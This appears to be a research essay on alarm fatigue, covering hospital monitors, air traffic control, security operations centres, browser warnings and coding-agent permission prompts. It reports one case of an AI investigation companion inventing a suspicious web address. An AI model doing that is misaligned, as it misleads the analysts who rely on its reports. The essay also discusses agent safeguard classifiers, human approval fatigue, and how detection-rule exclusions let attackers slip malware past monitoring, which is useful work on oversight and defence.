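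The newer models still have a trade-off between false alarms and misses. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) compares two of them. One caught 26% of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 98% of patients without sepsis, while the other caught 90% and cleared 64%. If 1 patient in 20 had sepsis, about 41% of the first model's alerts would be true, but only about 12% of the second's. A hospital with enough staff to examine everyone the second model flags might still prefer it.

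Researchers often evaluate such models without measuring how the alerts affect patients. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) measured outcomes in actual care. Trials that measure these outcomes capture the combined effect of true and false alerts, including any decline in clinicians' vigilance during the trial, but they do not isolate that decline or show whether it grows over the years. A similar trial of a coding assistant would compare how many security flaws reach customers with and without its warnings. That comparison would be more informative than the assistant's predictive value alone.

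### Why air traffic controllers did not miss true alerts

Air traffic controllers are the main counter-example to the cry-wolf effect. Their conflict-alert software projects aircraft paths and warns if two aircraft may come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) started from the view that the cry-wolf effect had contributed to some midair collisions. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, they used radar tracks from around 495 alerts to check whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft then changed course.

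They found that 45% of the alerts were false, but they saw no sign that false alerts led controllers to miss true ones or answer them late. A companion paper by the same team, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that 47% of 497 alerts at five facilities were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more cases in which aircraft came too close to each other.

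Wickens and colleagues explain this by pointing out that controllers watch the traffic all the time and often changed an aircraft's course before the software warned them. The alert is a backup to their own judgement, so even if they distrusted it completely, they would still see most conflicts developing.

The alerts may also have been too reliable to produce much of a cry-wolf effect. More than half were true, and in the laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, that proportion was enough to keep most responses quick. By contrast, only 1% of alarms needed action on the hospital ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. A modest effect would also have been hard to detect with only five facilities to compare.

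Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were unnecessary at centres handling aircraft between airports, and 44% at those handling aircraft near airports. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so an alert about a real conflict that the controller had already solved could count as unnecessary. Their figures include nuisance alerts, which may be why the 62% is higher than the 45% found by Wickens and colleagues.

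The controllers' record is only partly reassuring about AI assistants. A developer who wrote the search page knows where the customer's text goes, much as a controller knows where the aircraft are going, and may have prevented the injection flaw before the assistant looks for it. A developer merging code that an AI agent wrote lacks that knowledge and needs the warning more, so distrust of it would do more harm, as with the airport screeners described earlier.

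### Deaths blamed on alarm fatigue

Reports of deaths are the most worrying evidence about ignored alarms, but they are hard to interpret. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. Paine and colleagues write that the case for making alarms a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, databases of reported incidents and small studies.

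An incident database can't give the risk per alarm, because it doesn't show how many similar alarms staff answered in time or how many incidents nobody reported. The cause is also a judgement made afterwards. Suppose a patient dies after a nurse misses an alarm while treating someone else. An investigator might call this alarm fatigue because the ward had hundreds of alarms that day, but the nurse might have missed it on a quiet ward too. Nurses may also miss an alarm because the volume was too low or the sensor had failed.

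Such deaths show how dangerous an unanswered alarm can be, but counting them can't show how many patients would have lived if there had been fewer false alarms. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar wards with different numbers of false alarms, preferably assigned at random, and observe enough true emergencies to measure the difference. True emergencies are rare, so such a trial would have to be very large.

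### What hospitals gained by reducing alarms

Hospitals can cut alarms considerably. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight attempts that used methods such as wider alarm limits, short delays before an alarm sounds, and fresh electrodes every day. One children's ward that combined several of these went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40. Alarms fell by 46% on two adult units after they began changing electrodes daily, though the researchers reported no statistical test.

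Reducing alarms may also mean that staff get fewer warnings about patients who need help. In one randomized trial, staff in a recovery unit used an oxygen alarm limit of 85% instead of the usual 90%, which cut alarms by 61%. But 6% of patients then had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the usual limit. According to a later analysis of the same data, delaying alarms by 15 seconds would have cut them by a similar amount, but sudden, severe drops would have been detected later.

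A more selective approach is to adjust the monitors of the few patients who set off most of the alarms. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, tested this on eight units of a children's hospital. On four units, chosen by coin flip, staff at the daily safety meeting received a list of up to four patients with the most alarms and discussed what to change. The other four continued as before.

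The meetings made no clear difference to alarm rates across whole units. The estimated effect was two fewer alarms per patient per day, with a range of uncertainty from seven fewer to six more. The teams discussed less than one patient per unit per day on average, too few to affect the total. The children they did discuss had 97 fewer alarms a day, relative to the change among children they did not discuss, but this second comparison was not randomized. The researchers found no emergencies that resulted from the changes.

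Teams agreed on changes in 62% of the discussions. The most common change was to stop monitoring the child altogether, followed by monitoring only when the child was asleep or unsupervised. So much of the improvement came from deciding that some children did not need a monitor. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) is a randomized trial of a different kind of alarm, which warns staff when patients get up. Wards that often used these alarms also reduced their use, with results no worse than usual care. The researchers could not tell whether removing the alarms completely would be as safe.

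If false alarms cause a cry-wolf effect, nurses should answer the remaining alarms faster once the false ones are removed. Few hospital trials have tested this directly. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) found that nurses who used a reminder tool responded faster and had fewer repeated alarms. But the tool was meant to improve how nurses handled alarms generally, so their faster responses may not mean they trusted the alarms more.

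The recent review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) covers nine intensive care studies and finds less alarm burden and fatigue, but reports that researchers rarely measured what happened to patients. In another recent review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) consider it uncertain whether the improvements last.

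The hospital trials nonetheless suggest where a software team should start. Bonafide and colleagues noted in 2018 that 9% to 25% of patients cause most of the alarms on children's wards. If a few files or types of report cause most of an assistant's false warnings, the team could correct those first without changing its general threshold. The team should then track how quickly developers respond to the remaining true warnings, because developers may receive fewer warnings without becoming more vigilant.

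## Security operations centres: what analysts and their systems do with false alerts

Security teams write exceptions into their detection rules so that the same harmless activity doesn't trigger another alert. This saves a lot of work, but an exception can also hide a real attack that looks like that activity. Hospitals, by contrast, mostly reduce needless alarms by changing monitor settings or taking patients off monitors.

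### One alert, from rule to closure

In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a manager at a security company described a rule that raised false alarms on the network of one client, a furniture seller. The rule looked for the words "drop table", a command that attackers can use in an SQL injection to delete part of a database. The seller stocked a drop table, apparently a side table that folds down, and every sale of one set off the alarm. The manager thought the rule was poor but said that the team couldn't turn it off.

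Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres (SOCs) and interviewed 21 analysts, engineers and managers from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. All seven handled alerts in a similar way. Detection tools sent alerts and activity logs to a central system, which combined related ones into an alarm. An analyst looked at what set off the alarm, which machine it came from and what that machine was for, then closed the alarm or escalated it. Companies that monitored other organisations usually escalated to the customer, who decided what to do.

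Analysts often need information that is not in the alarm. One team was puzzled by a surge of unusual traffic until it found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to a second company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. Layman and Roden describe a simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

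False alarms don't always make analysts escalate less. An engineer at one monitoring company said that most analysts there were afraid not to raise alarms with customers, so they raised many. Customers then receive the false alarms and may be the ones who start ignoring alarms.

Earlier false alarms may have led security staff at the American retailer Target to ignore a real one in 2013. The company's security team in Bangalore saw a malware alarm and escalated it to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The attackers went on to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but we can't tell from one case whether earlier false alarms were the reason.

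### What analysts call a false positive

The title of the interview study comes from one lead analyst's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The analyst said that staff still had to look at them. In the survey, one respondent said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives. But they were evenly split on whether detection systems were inadequate, which seemed odd if nearly all the alarms were wrong. The interviews suggested that the split arose because most of the alarms people called false positives were benign triggers, in which the rule had matched what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate. One rule, for example, flagged outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly kept.

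Benign triggers include both nuisance warnings and unfounded ones. The Java alarm is a nuisance warning, because the old version really is vulnerable. The furniture alarm is unfounded, because there is no SQL injection, even though the alarm matches its rule perfectly. Analysts can reasonably put both in one category, since neither means the tool has malfunctioned, but someone who wants to know how often warnings are true has to separate them.

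Analysts seemed to care about understanding an alarm as well as about its accuracy. One incident responder said they couldn't have much respect for tools that gave no usable reason for an alarm. Analysts thought better of alarms they had designed themselves for a particular organisation. This fits the driving experiment by Lees and Lee, in which people trusted needless alarms more when they could see the cause.

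Analysts may find it hard to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from that centre. The employees distinguished true from false alarms 83% of the time, but rarely gave a correct justification. If this is common, colleagues who read an analyst's reason for closing an alarm may learn little about whether closing it was right.

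### A centre with 115 million alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly measured the alerts at a centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The centre's network monitoring tool produced about 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day.

If each of the centre's nine staff checked 12 alerts an hour for eight hours, the rate Erbacher assumed, they would get through 864 a day, less than 4% of even the lowest daily figure. So even conscientious analysts can't judge most alerts themselves. Since 2020, the centre has handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address involved.

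Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers. The predictive value of the alerts therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as true:

| Alerts counted as true | Predictive value |
|---|---|
| **Successful attacks only** | 0.01% |
| **Successful and failed attacks** | about 27% |
| **All attacks and benign triggers** | about 76% |

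The first figure measures the chance that an alert reveals a break-in, while the last is closer to how often the rules matched what they were meant to.

A single attack can set off many alerts, so there are fewer separate attacks than even the 0.01% figure suggests. In November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a badly configured database and used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The attack set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them after the attacker was inside.

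The centre also had many misses, despite the large number of alerts. It recorded 11 successful attacks during the period, and analysts could not have found 4 of them even by reading every network alert.

The researchers expect their results to reflect the kind of organisation they studied. Scientists from around the world connect to parts of its network, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from normal use than at a company with a closed network. The researchers had no data on alerts from individual computers. They measured the alerts but did not test whether large numbers of false ones made analysts slower to notice a true one.

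### Exclusions that nobody removes

A team that can't check all its alerts has good reason to prevent some of them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied how people do this in Sigma, a public collection of detection rules used by many security products and teams. Organisations rarely show researchers their own rules, because doing so would reveal which attacks those organisations can't detect.

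One Sigma rule warns when a program reads the memory where Windows keeps login credentials. Some legitimate programs do this too. In November 2021, a maintainer added an exclusion, a single line that makes the rule ignore a Windows program that had been causing false alarms.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote software to find changes to rules' exclusions in 8,234 revisions over nine years. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more and 37 with fewer. The average rule had less than 0.1 exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026, so exclusions did not increase just because there were more rules.

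False alarms were at least part of the reason maintainers added exclusions. They mentioned things like false positives, noise or legitimate activity in 31% of their notes on added exclusions, compared with 3% of notes on revisions that neither added nor removed any.

The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, allowing for those too recent to have been followed that long. About three-quarters of removals came within a year, and almost none came after two years.

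Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is because people review a rule when it produces an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert that would have prompted a review. Similarly, the developer described earlier stops checking an assistant's warnings and so never learns that they have improved. But that developer still sees the warnings and may happen to check one, whereas an excluded alert never appears.

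Maintainers also don't seem to have removed the riskiest exclusions first. On rules that were the only ones in the collection to cover a particular attack technique, 63 of 71 exclusions were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on rules with some backup. Seventy-one cases are too few to rule out a modest difference, but there is no sign of a large one.

Many exclusions identify a harmless program by its file name or location. Of 5,336 such entries, 64.1% could match a program without administrator rights if the program's author chose the right name or folder. If a rule ignores everything called chrome.exe, for example, an attacker can give their malware that name. Another 33.0% specify locations where only someone with special privileges can put a file.

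The 64.1% figure probably overstates the number of gaps that attackers could use, because some exclusions have further conditions that the classification ignored. The study didn't observe any attacks, but it cites work by Uetz and colleagues, who evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a working company network.

In one rule in the collection, sensible decisions added up to a large gap. The rule warns when a program loads a component that handles Windows backup copies, which ransomware does just before it encrypts files. Maintainers added 27 exclusions. Of these, 24 are still in force and the other three changed only in spelling. In October 2022, the rule began to ignore everything in the two folders where Windows normally installs programs. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace these folders with the exact backup programs they use. Anyone who copies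 the rule without doing so gets the whole gap, which has been there for three and a half years.

An organisation can therefore lose vigilance permanently through its exclusion rules, even if none of its staff are tired or distrustful. Its analysts might answer every remaining alarm within a minute and still miss an attack because a rule suppressed the alert. Their response times and trust might even improve, because they would see fewer false alarms. This would look like a success in studies that measure only how people respond to alarms.

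How common this is inside organisations is unknown, because the study covers one public collection whose maintainers respond to reports from many places. A centre might review its exclusions every year or add hundreds of its own. The software that found the exclusions also made mistakes. When one researcher checked a sample by hand, 83% of the detected additions that could be judged were real. The ratio of additions to withdrawals is more reliable than either count.

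Many exclusions are good decisions. The researchers would leave alone the 18.4% of file entries that name a specific program in a protected location, and start a review with the 12.3% that are both broad and easy for an attacker to match. They also suggest giving each exclusion a review date. Better rules would reduce the need for exclusions. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules that matched very general signs of an attack, or did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, caused much more work. A centre that applied the study's design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

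The web shop's developers could create the same problem if, after several false reports about the search page, they told the assistant to stop reporting SQL injection there. That would be reasonable while the page used parameterized queries. But if someone later rewrote the page to put customers' text directly into the SQL command, the assistant would follow the old instruction and not report the flaw. An instruction that expired whenever the database code changed would be safer.

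### What analysts ask of an AI assistant

Analysts now also use language models to investigate alerts. Singh, Tariq and colleagues analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked these models over 10 months (*LLMs in the SOC*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and wording their reports, and made the decisions themselves, according to Banstola, Irving and colleagues (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). About 31% of the questions were about understanding commands, such as those an intruder might have run on a computer.

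Banstola and colleagues built an AI companion that investigates alerts for analysts. Two of the researchers took jobs as analysts in a university's security centre and based its design on the daily work they and their coworkers did there. When given an alert, the companion searches the centre's logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the owner of the computer involved and drafts a report. It can't change any systems, so a mistaken investigation by itself only wastes time.

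The other analysts tried the companion on only three alerts in the first four weeks or more, and one of them insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use rose afterwards, and analysts used it on 48% of alerts in the last four weeks of the trial. The screenshots were probably not the only reason, because the researchers also changed the report layout and analysts wrote their own instructions for the companion. The screenshots gave analysts evidence for checking its work that the language model had not written, which may be why they found this evidence more convincing.

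Six analysts used the companion on 108 alerts and sent it follow-up messages on only 17. Most often they asked for the underlying evidence or a different format, and sometimes whether it had skipped a step. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of alerts and deleted its recommended action on about a third.

Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge that the companion had no way to look up. The companion was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were about a service that lets people reach a computer from outside the network. The service can help an attacker, but the analysts knew that students at this university often used it for their own projects.

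In seven cases, the companion called an alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless. The researchers considered six of these matters of judgement and one a clear error. In that case, the alert included a link about a type of malware as background information, and the companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine without being evidence of an infection, so analysts still have to decide whether what a screenshot shows supports the warning.

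In another case, the companion invented a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any of its search results. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant.

The evidence that analysts stayed vigilant is weaker for the 38 alerts the companion called harmless. Judging by the published counts, analysts closed all 38 as harmless too. These decisions may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the study can't show whether an attack was among them. One analyst said near the end of the study that they no longer worked on alerts without the companion.

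Other practitioners worry about this kind of reliance. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who worked in security centres and had used language models. Most welcomed help with reports and summaries but did not want the models to detect or analyse attacks. They expected that as they delegated more, they would worry less about false positives and more about attacks missed through over-reliance. Thurner and colleagues recorded these opinions but did not measure how often attacks are missed this way.

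### What an AI filter hides

Some AI systems decide which alerts analysts see. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such systems and finds that only a small share of the main studies tested them in working centres. It recommends that researchers report how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate, because a filter can also shorten the queue by removing alerts about real threats.

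Studies don't always report the share of real threats that a system catches. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of AI agents that divide up the investigation of an alert. The group's false-alarm rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The paper lists the share of real threats caught among its measures but doesn't report it. Several of the researchers work for a security company.

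The other scores imply that the group of agents missed about 22% of the alerts that needed action and the single agent about 31%, so the group was better in both respects.

About 39% of the alerts in that test needed action, a far higher share than in most real queues. Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real threats, and closes every alert the agents consider harmless. If the error rates stayed the same, analysts would see about 1,430 alerts, of which about 8 would be real. The centre would close the other 2 real threats along with nearly 8,600 harmless alerts.

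This is a large improvement if the analysts only had time to check 1,430 alerts anyway. If they picked that many at random, they would find 1 or 2 of the 10 threats. The filter does worse than a team that could check every alert carefully, but few centres have such a team. A fair test would compare the threats a centre catches using the filter with those it caught before, when analysts used their own judgement to decide which alerts to skip.

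Most alerts that pass the filter are also still false, which is the cause of the cry-wolf effect. Analysts in this example would see one real threat in about 180 alerts instead of one in 1,000. They would still spend nearly all their time on false alerts and might start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

When a filter closes alerts, the biggest change is that missed threats become harder to see. A manager can see a backlog of unread alerts and ask for more staff, but alerts closed by the filter look like finished work. Analysts would soon notice if the filter let through too many false alerts, but they might not learn that it had closed a real one until the damage appeared. A company that adjusts the filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it close more alerts.

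Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested a model that combines weak signals from many alerts at a company with over 50,000 employees. It missed none of the 592 known attacks and produced 2 false positives. This suggests that a filter can shorten the queue without missing many attacks. But the 592 could not include attacks that nobody at the company had discovered, so the true miss rate could be higher than zero.

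In the example above, a team that rechecked a random sample of 100 closed alerts a day would find a missed threat about once every 39 days. It would learn faster by regularly planting harmless imitations of known attacks and counting how many reach an analyst. These tests would also reveal attacks that old exclusions keep from producing any alert, which a check of closed alerts would miss.

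## Browser warnings and permission prompts: what ordinary users do

A security warning interrupts ordinary users while they are doing something else, such as checking a bank balance, and unlike security analysts, whose job includes reading alerts, they usually have no training in what it means. Browser makers have recorded how people respond to tens of millions of these warnings, many of them false.

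### What a certificate warning says

When a browser connects to a secure website, it encrypts the traffic and checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. If the check fails, the browser stops and shows a warning, often called an SSL warning after an older name for the encryption. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, explain that the possible attacker is somewhere on the network between the user and the site, so the site itself may be legitimate. A user who sees the warning while visiting their bank's site from an airport should therefore consider whether they trust the Wi-Fi, even if they trust the bank.

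Some certificate warnings do signal real attacks. Felt and colleagues mention warnings that Syrians saw when their telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and others that alerted people in China to attacks on Google and GitHub. These cases qualify Herley's argument that people could reasonably ignore certificate warnings because practically all of them were false.

A browser usually can't tell an ordinary mistake from an attack. If a web shop forgets to renew its certificate, all its customers get a false warning, because the certificate has expired but nobody is attacking them. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, cite an earlier finding that such mistakes set off false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites. In their own Chrome data, 18% of certificate warnings were about expired certificates and 25% were about certificates issued for a different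 address. Another 56% were about certificates from an issuer the browser didn't trust, which often means that the site made its own.

Felt's slides *Improving SSL warnings* list causes of these warnings other than a fault in the site, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks.

### Why experts thought nobody heeded warnings

In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information online and showed them certificate warnings on the way. Akhawe and Felt give the share who clicked through, meaning that they dismissed the warning and went on to the site:

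| Browser | Own bank's site | University library's site |
|---|---|---|
| **Firefox 2** | 90% | 95% |
| **Internet Explorer 7** | 90% | 100% |
| **Firefox 3** | 55% | 60% |

People were only slightly more careful with their bank accounts than with a library catalogue. Firefox 3's warning worked better, but partly because it was hard to get past. According to Felt and colleagues, some participants found it so complicated that they asked to switch browsers.

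Many experts concluded that warnings were useless. Researcher Lorrie Faith Cranor said in iTnews' *Browser SSL warnings shown to be ineffective*, "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them."

### What 25 million warnings showed

Akhawe and Felt tested this belief by measuring how people responded to warnings in everyday browsing. They added counters to Firefox and Chrome and collected data in May and June 2013 on 25.4 million warnings that users could dismiss. The data came from users who shared their browser statistics. The table shows the share of these warnings that people clicked through.

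| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| **Malware** | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| **Phishing** | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| **Certificate** | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warning types, people heeded most of the warnings they saw. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which people ignored about as often as the warnings in earlier experiments. The Firefox certificate figure is less certain than the others because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, shown to users of pre-release versions.

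One reason for the better results is that browser makers had replaced the small pop-up boxes and toolbar icons tested in several of the older experiments with warnings that fill the page. Another reason is that participants in a laboratory have little to fear. When a different team repeated the study by Sunshine and colleagues, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 experiment with a bank's website, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

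The results fit the idea that people heed warnings more when the warnings are usually true. Malware and phishing warnings came from a list of dangerous sites that was almost always right, while many certificate warnings were false. But this difference in accuracy can't explain why Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users.

Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations for this 37-point gap. Chrome didn't let users dismiss certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures excluded those warnings, which could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site but visited a second one nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

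The warning's appearance also mattered. When Chrome's developers briefly showed some users a version of the Firefox warning, the share of warnings they heeded rose from 30% to 44%. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, reports this experiment and attributes to design a third to a half of the gap between the two browsers in how often users heeded warnings.

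These counts don't show how often people made the right decision, because the researchers couldn't tell which certificate warnings were true. Someone who leaves the web shop because its certificate has expired heeds the warning but gives up a purchase for no reason, and will probably never find out that the warning was false. Someone who clicks through will see the shop working normally and may decide the warning was false, although the shop would look the same if an attacker were reading the traffic. Browser users therefore get little of the feedback from which people in the alarm experiments learned to adjust.

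### Heeding a warning without understanding it

Felt and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand and obey. They removed the technical terms and cut the main text to one sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. They also made the button for leaving the site bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

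Researchers tested how well people understood the warning by collecting about 7,500 answers to one-question surveys. One question asked what might happen if the user ignored the warning while checking email: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text. This was an improvement, but random guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers.

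The researchers then showed different versions to users of Chrome's pre-release editions. People heeded 31% of the old warnings, 32% when only the text was new, and 58% when the design was new as well. Google released this last version to everyone in August 2014, and the share of warnings heeded rose from 37% to 62%. The share was still 61% several months later, so the effect was not just due to novelty.

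The new design roughly doubled obedience in the experiment, even though users still didn't understand the threat. It presumably increased obedience to false warnings too, since nothing in it helps users tell them from real ones. An AI company could likewise get developers to accept more of its assistant's security warnings by making "Apply fix" a bright button and "Ignore" a grey link. Developers would then fix more real flaws, but also rewrite more safe code.

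Felt and colleagues also worried that certificate warnings could undermine malware warnings, which are much more accurate. Users often confuse the two, so the researchers reserved red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings.

People often click through warnings for reasons that have little to do with how reliable the warnings are. One participant in the research by Sunshine and colleagues thought that using a Mac would protect them, but a Mac doesn't stop an attacker on the network. In another study, six people said they could ignore certificate warnings on bank sites because banks have good security. But a bank is unlikely to have set up its certificate wrongly, so a warning there is more likely to mean an attack. Most people may reason better than this. In the surveys by Felt and colleagues, respondents as a group thought an attack was more likely when paying bills than when watching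 films.

Users also disregard warnings because they appear at bad times. BYU's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016) describes a study with Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of people disregarded messages that appeared while they were typing, watching a video or uploading files.

### Attention falls even if no warning proves false

Akhawe and Felt found signs that people also stop looking at warnings they see often. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common kind, and made about half of those decisions within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer, and took about a second longer. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but click counts can't rule out another explanation. A site that makes its own certificate sets off the warning on every visit, so regular visitors may have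 thought about it once and had no reason to do so again.

Brain imaging can measure attention more directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and further after that.

Vance and colleagues followed this decline over a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Some of the software pictures were new each day, so the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

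People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per picture on the first day and 7.4 by the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. Judging by the published estimates, people seem to have regained about half of what they had lost the day before, too little to stop the decline over the week.

People in the scanner looked at the warnings less with repetition, even though these were only pictures and could not turn out to be false. This supports the earlier prediction that true warnings also lose attention if they keep looking the same. The trust experiments described earlier could not have shown this, because their alarms were often wrong.

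The scanner experiment showed people far more warnings than they would see in normal life and did not test whether they obeyed them. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with students' own Android phones. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them on these rules.

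Students saw about five permission screens a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose screens always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose screens changed each time, with different colours, symbols or animations, still rejected 76%.

Habituation may not explain all of the fall from 87% to 55%. All the apps were safe, so students who installed a risky-looking one came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But this was true of both groups, and students were assigned to them at random, so the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence that the warnings' appearance matters. The other 11 points, which both groups lost, could be due to distrust, boredom or habituation that the changing designs didn't prevent. After the experiment, students still rated the risky permissions 6 out of 7 for concern, so they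 had not forgotten which ones were dangerous.

Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes too. It is also unclear how much habituation affects responses to warnings people rarely see. Most Chrome users got at most one certificate warning a month, and the gain from the new design lasted for months.

People may become habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles something they see all the time. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked and felt, and the researchers concluded that fatigue was not the cause. A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, reports three more experiments,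 two of them in the field. It found that making warnings look different from notifications, or respond to different actions, reduced the carry-over of habituation.

### Coding agents that ask permission

Coding agents have given developers a new kind of permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command it ran on a developer's computer, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

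A permission prompt of this kind lets the developer decide whether the agent may do something. It isn't a warning that the action is dangerous, so it can't be unfounded, and a developer who approves it hasn't dismissed a threat report. Someone who approves every prompt may trust the agent completely or may have stopped reading, and a harmful command can get through in either case.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because if 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer who read every prompt carefully and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

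Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, 39% of which users rejected. The comparison suggests that users read some of what the agent shows them. But they can reject a plan just because they want something else built, so the rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous command.

Developers' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These settings carry the same risk as the exclusions that security teams add to their detection rules.

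Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment and didn't know what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so the 13.6% may be too low for developers at work, just as laboratory studies made browser users look more careless than they were. The lack of risk is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same early and late in a session. The fall looks like habituation, but testers had also seen dozens of harmless commands by then and had good reason to expect another. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest.

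### What replaced the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

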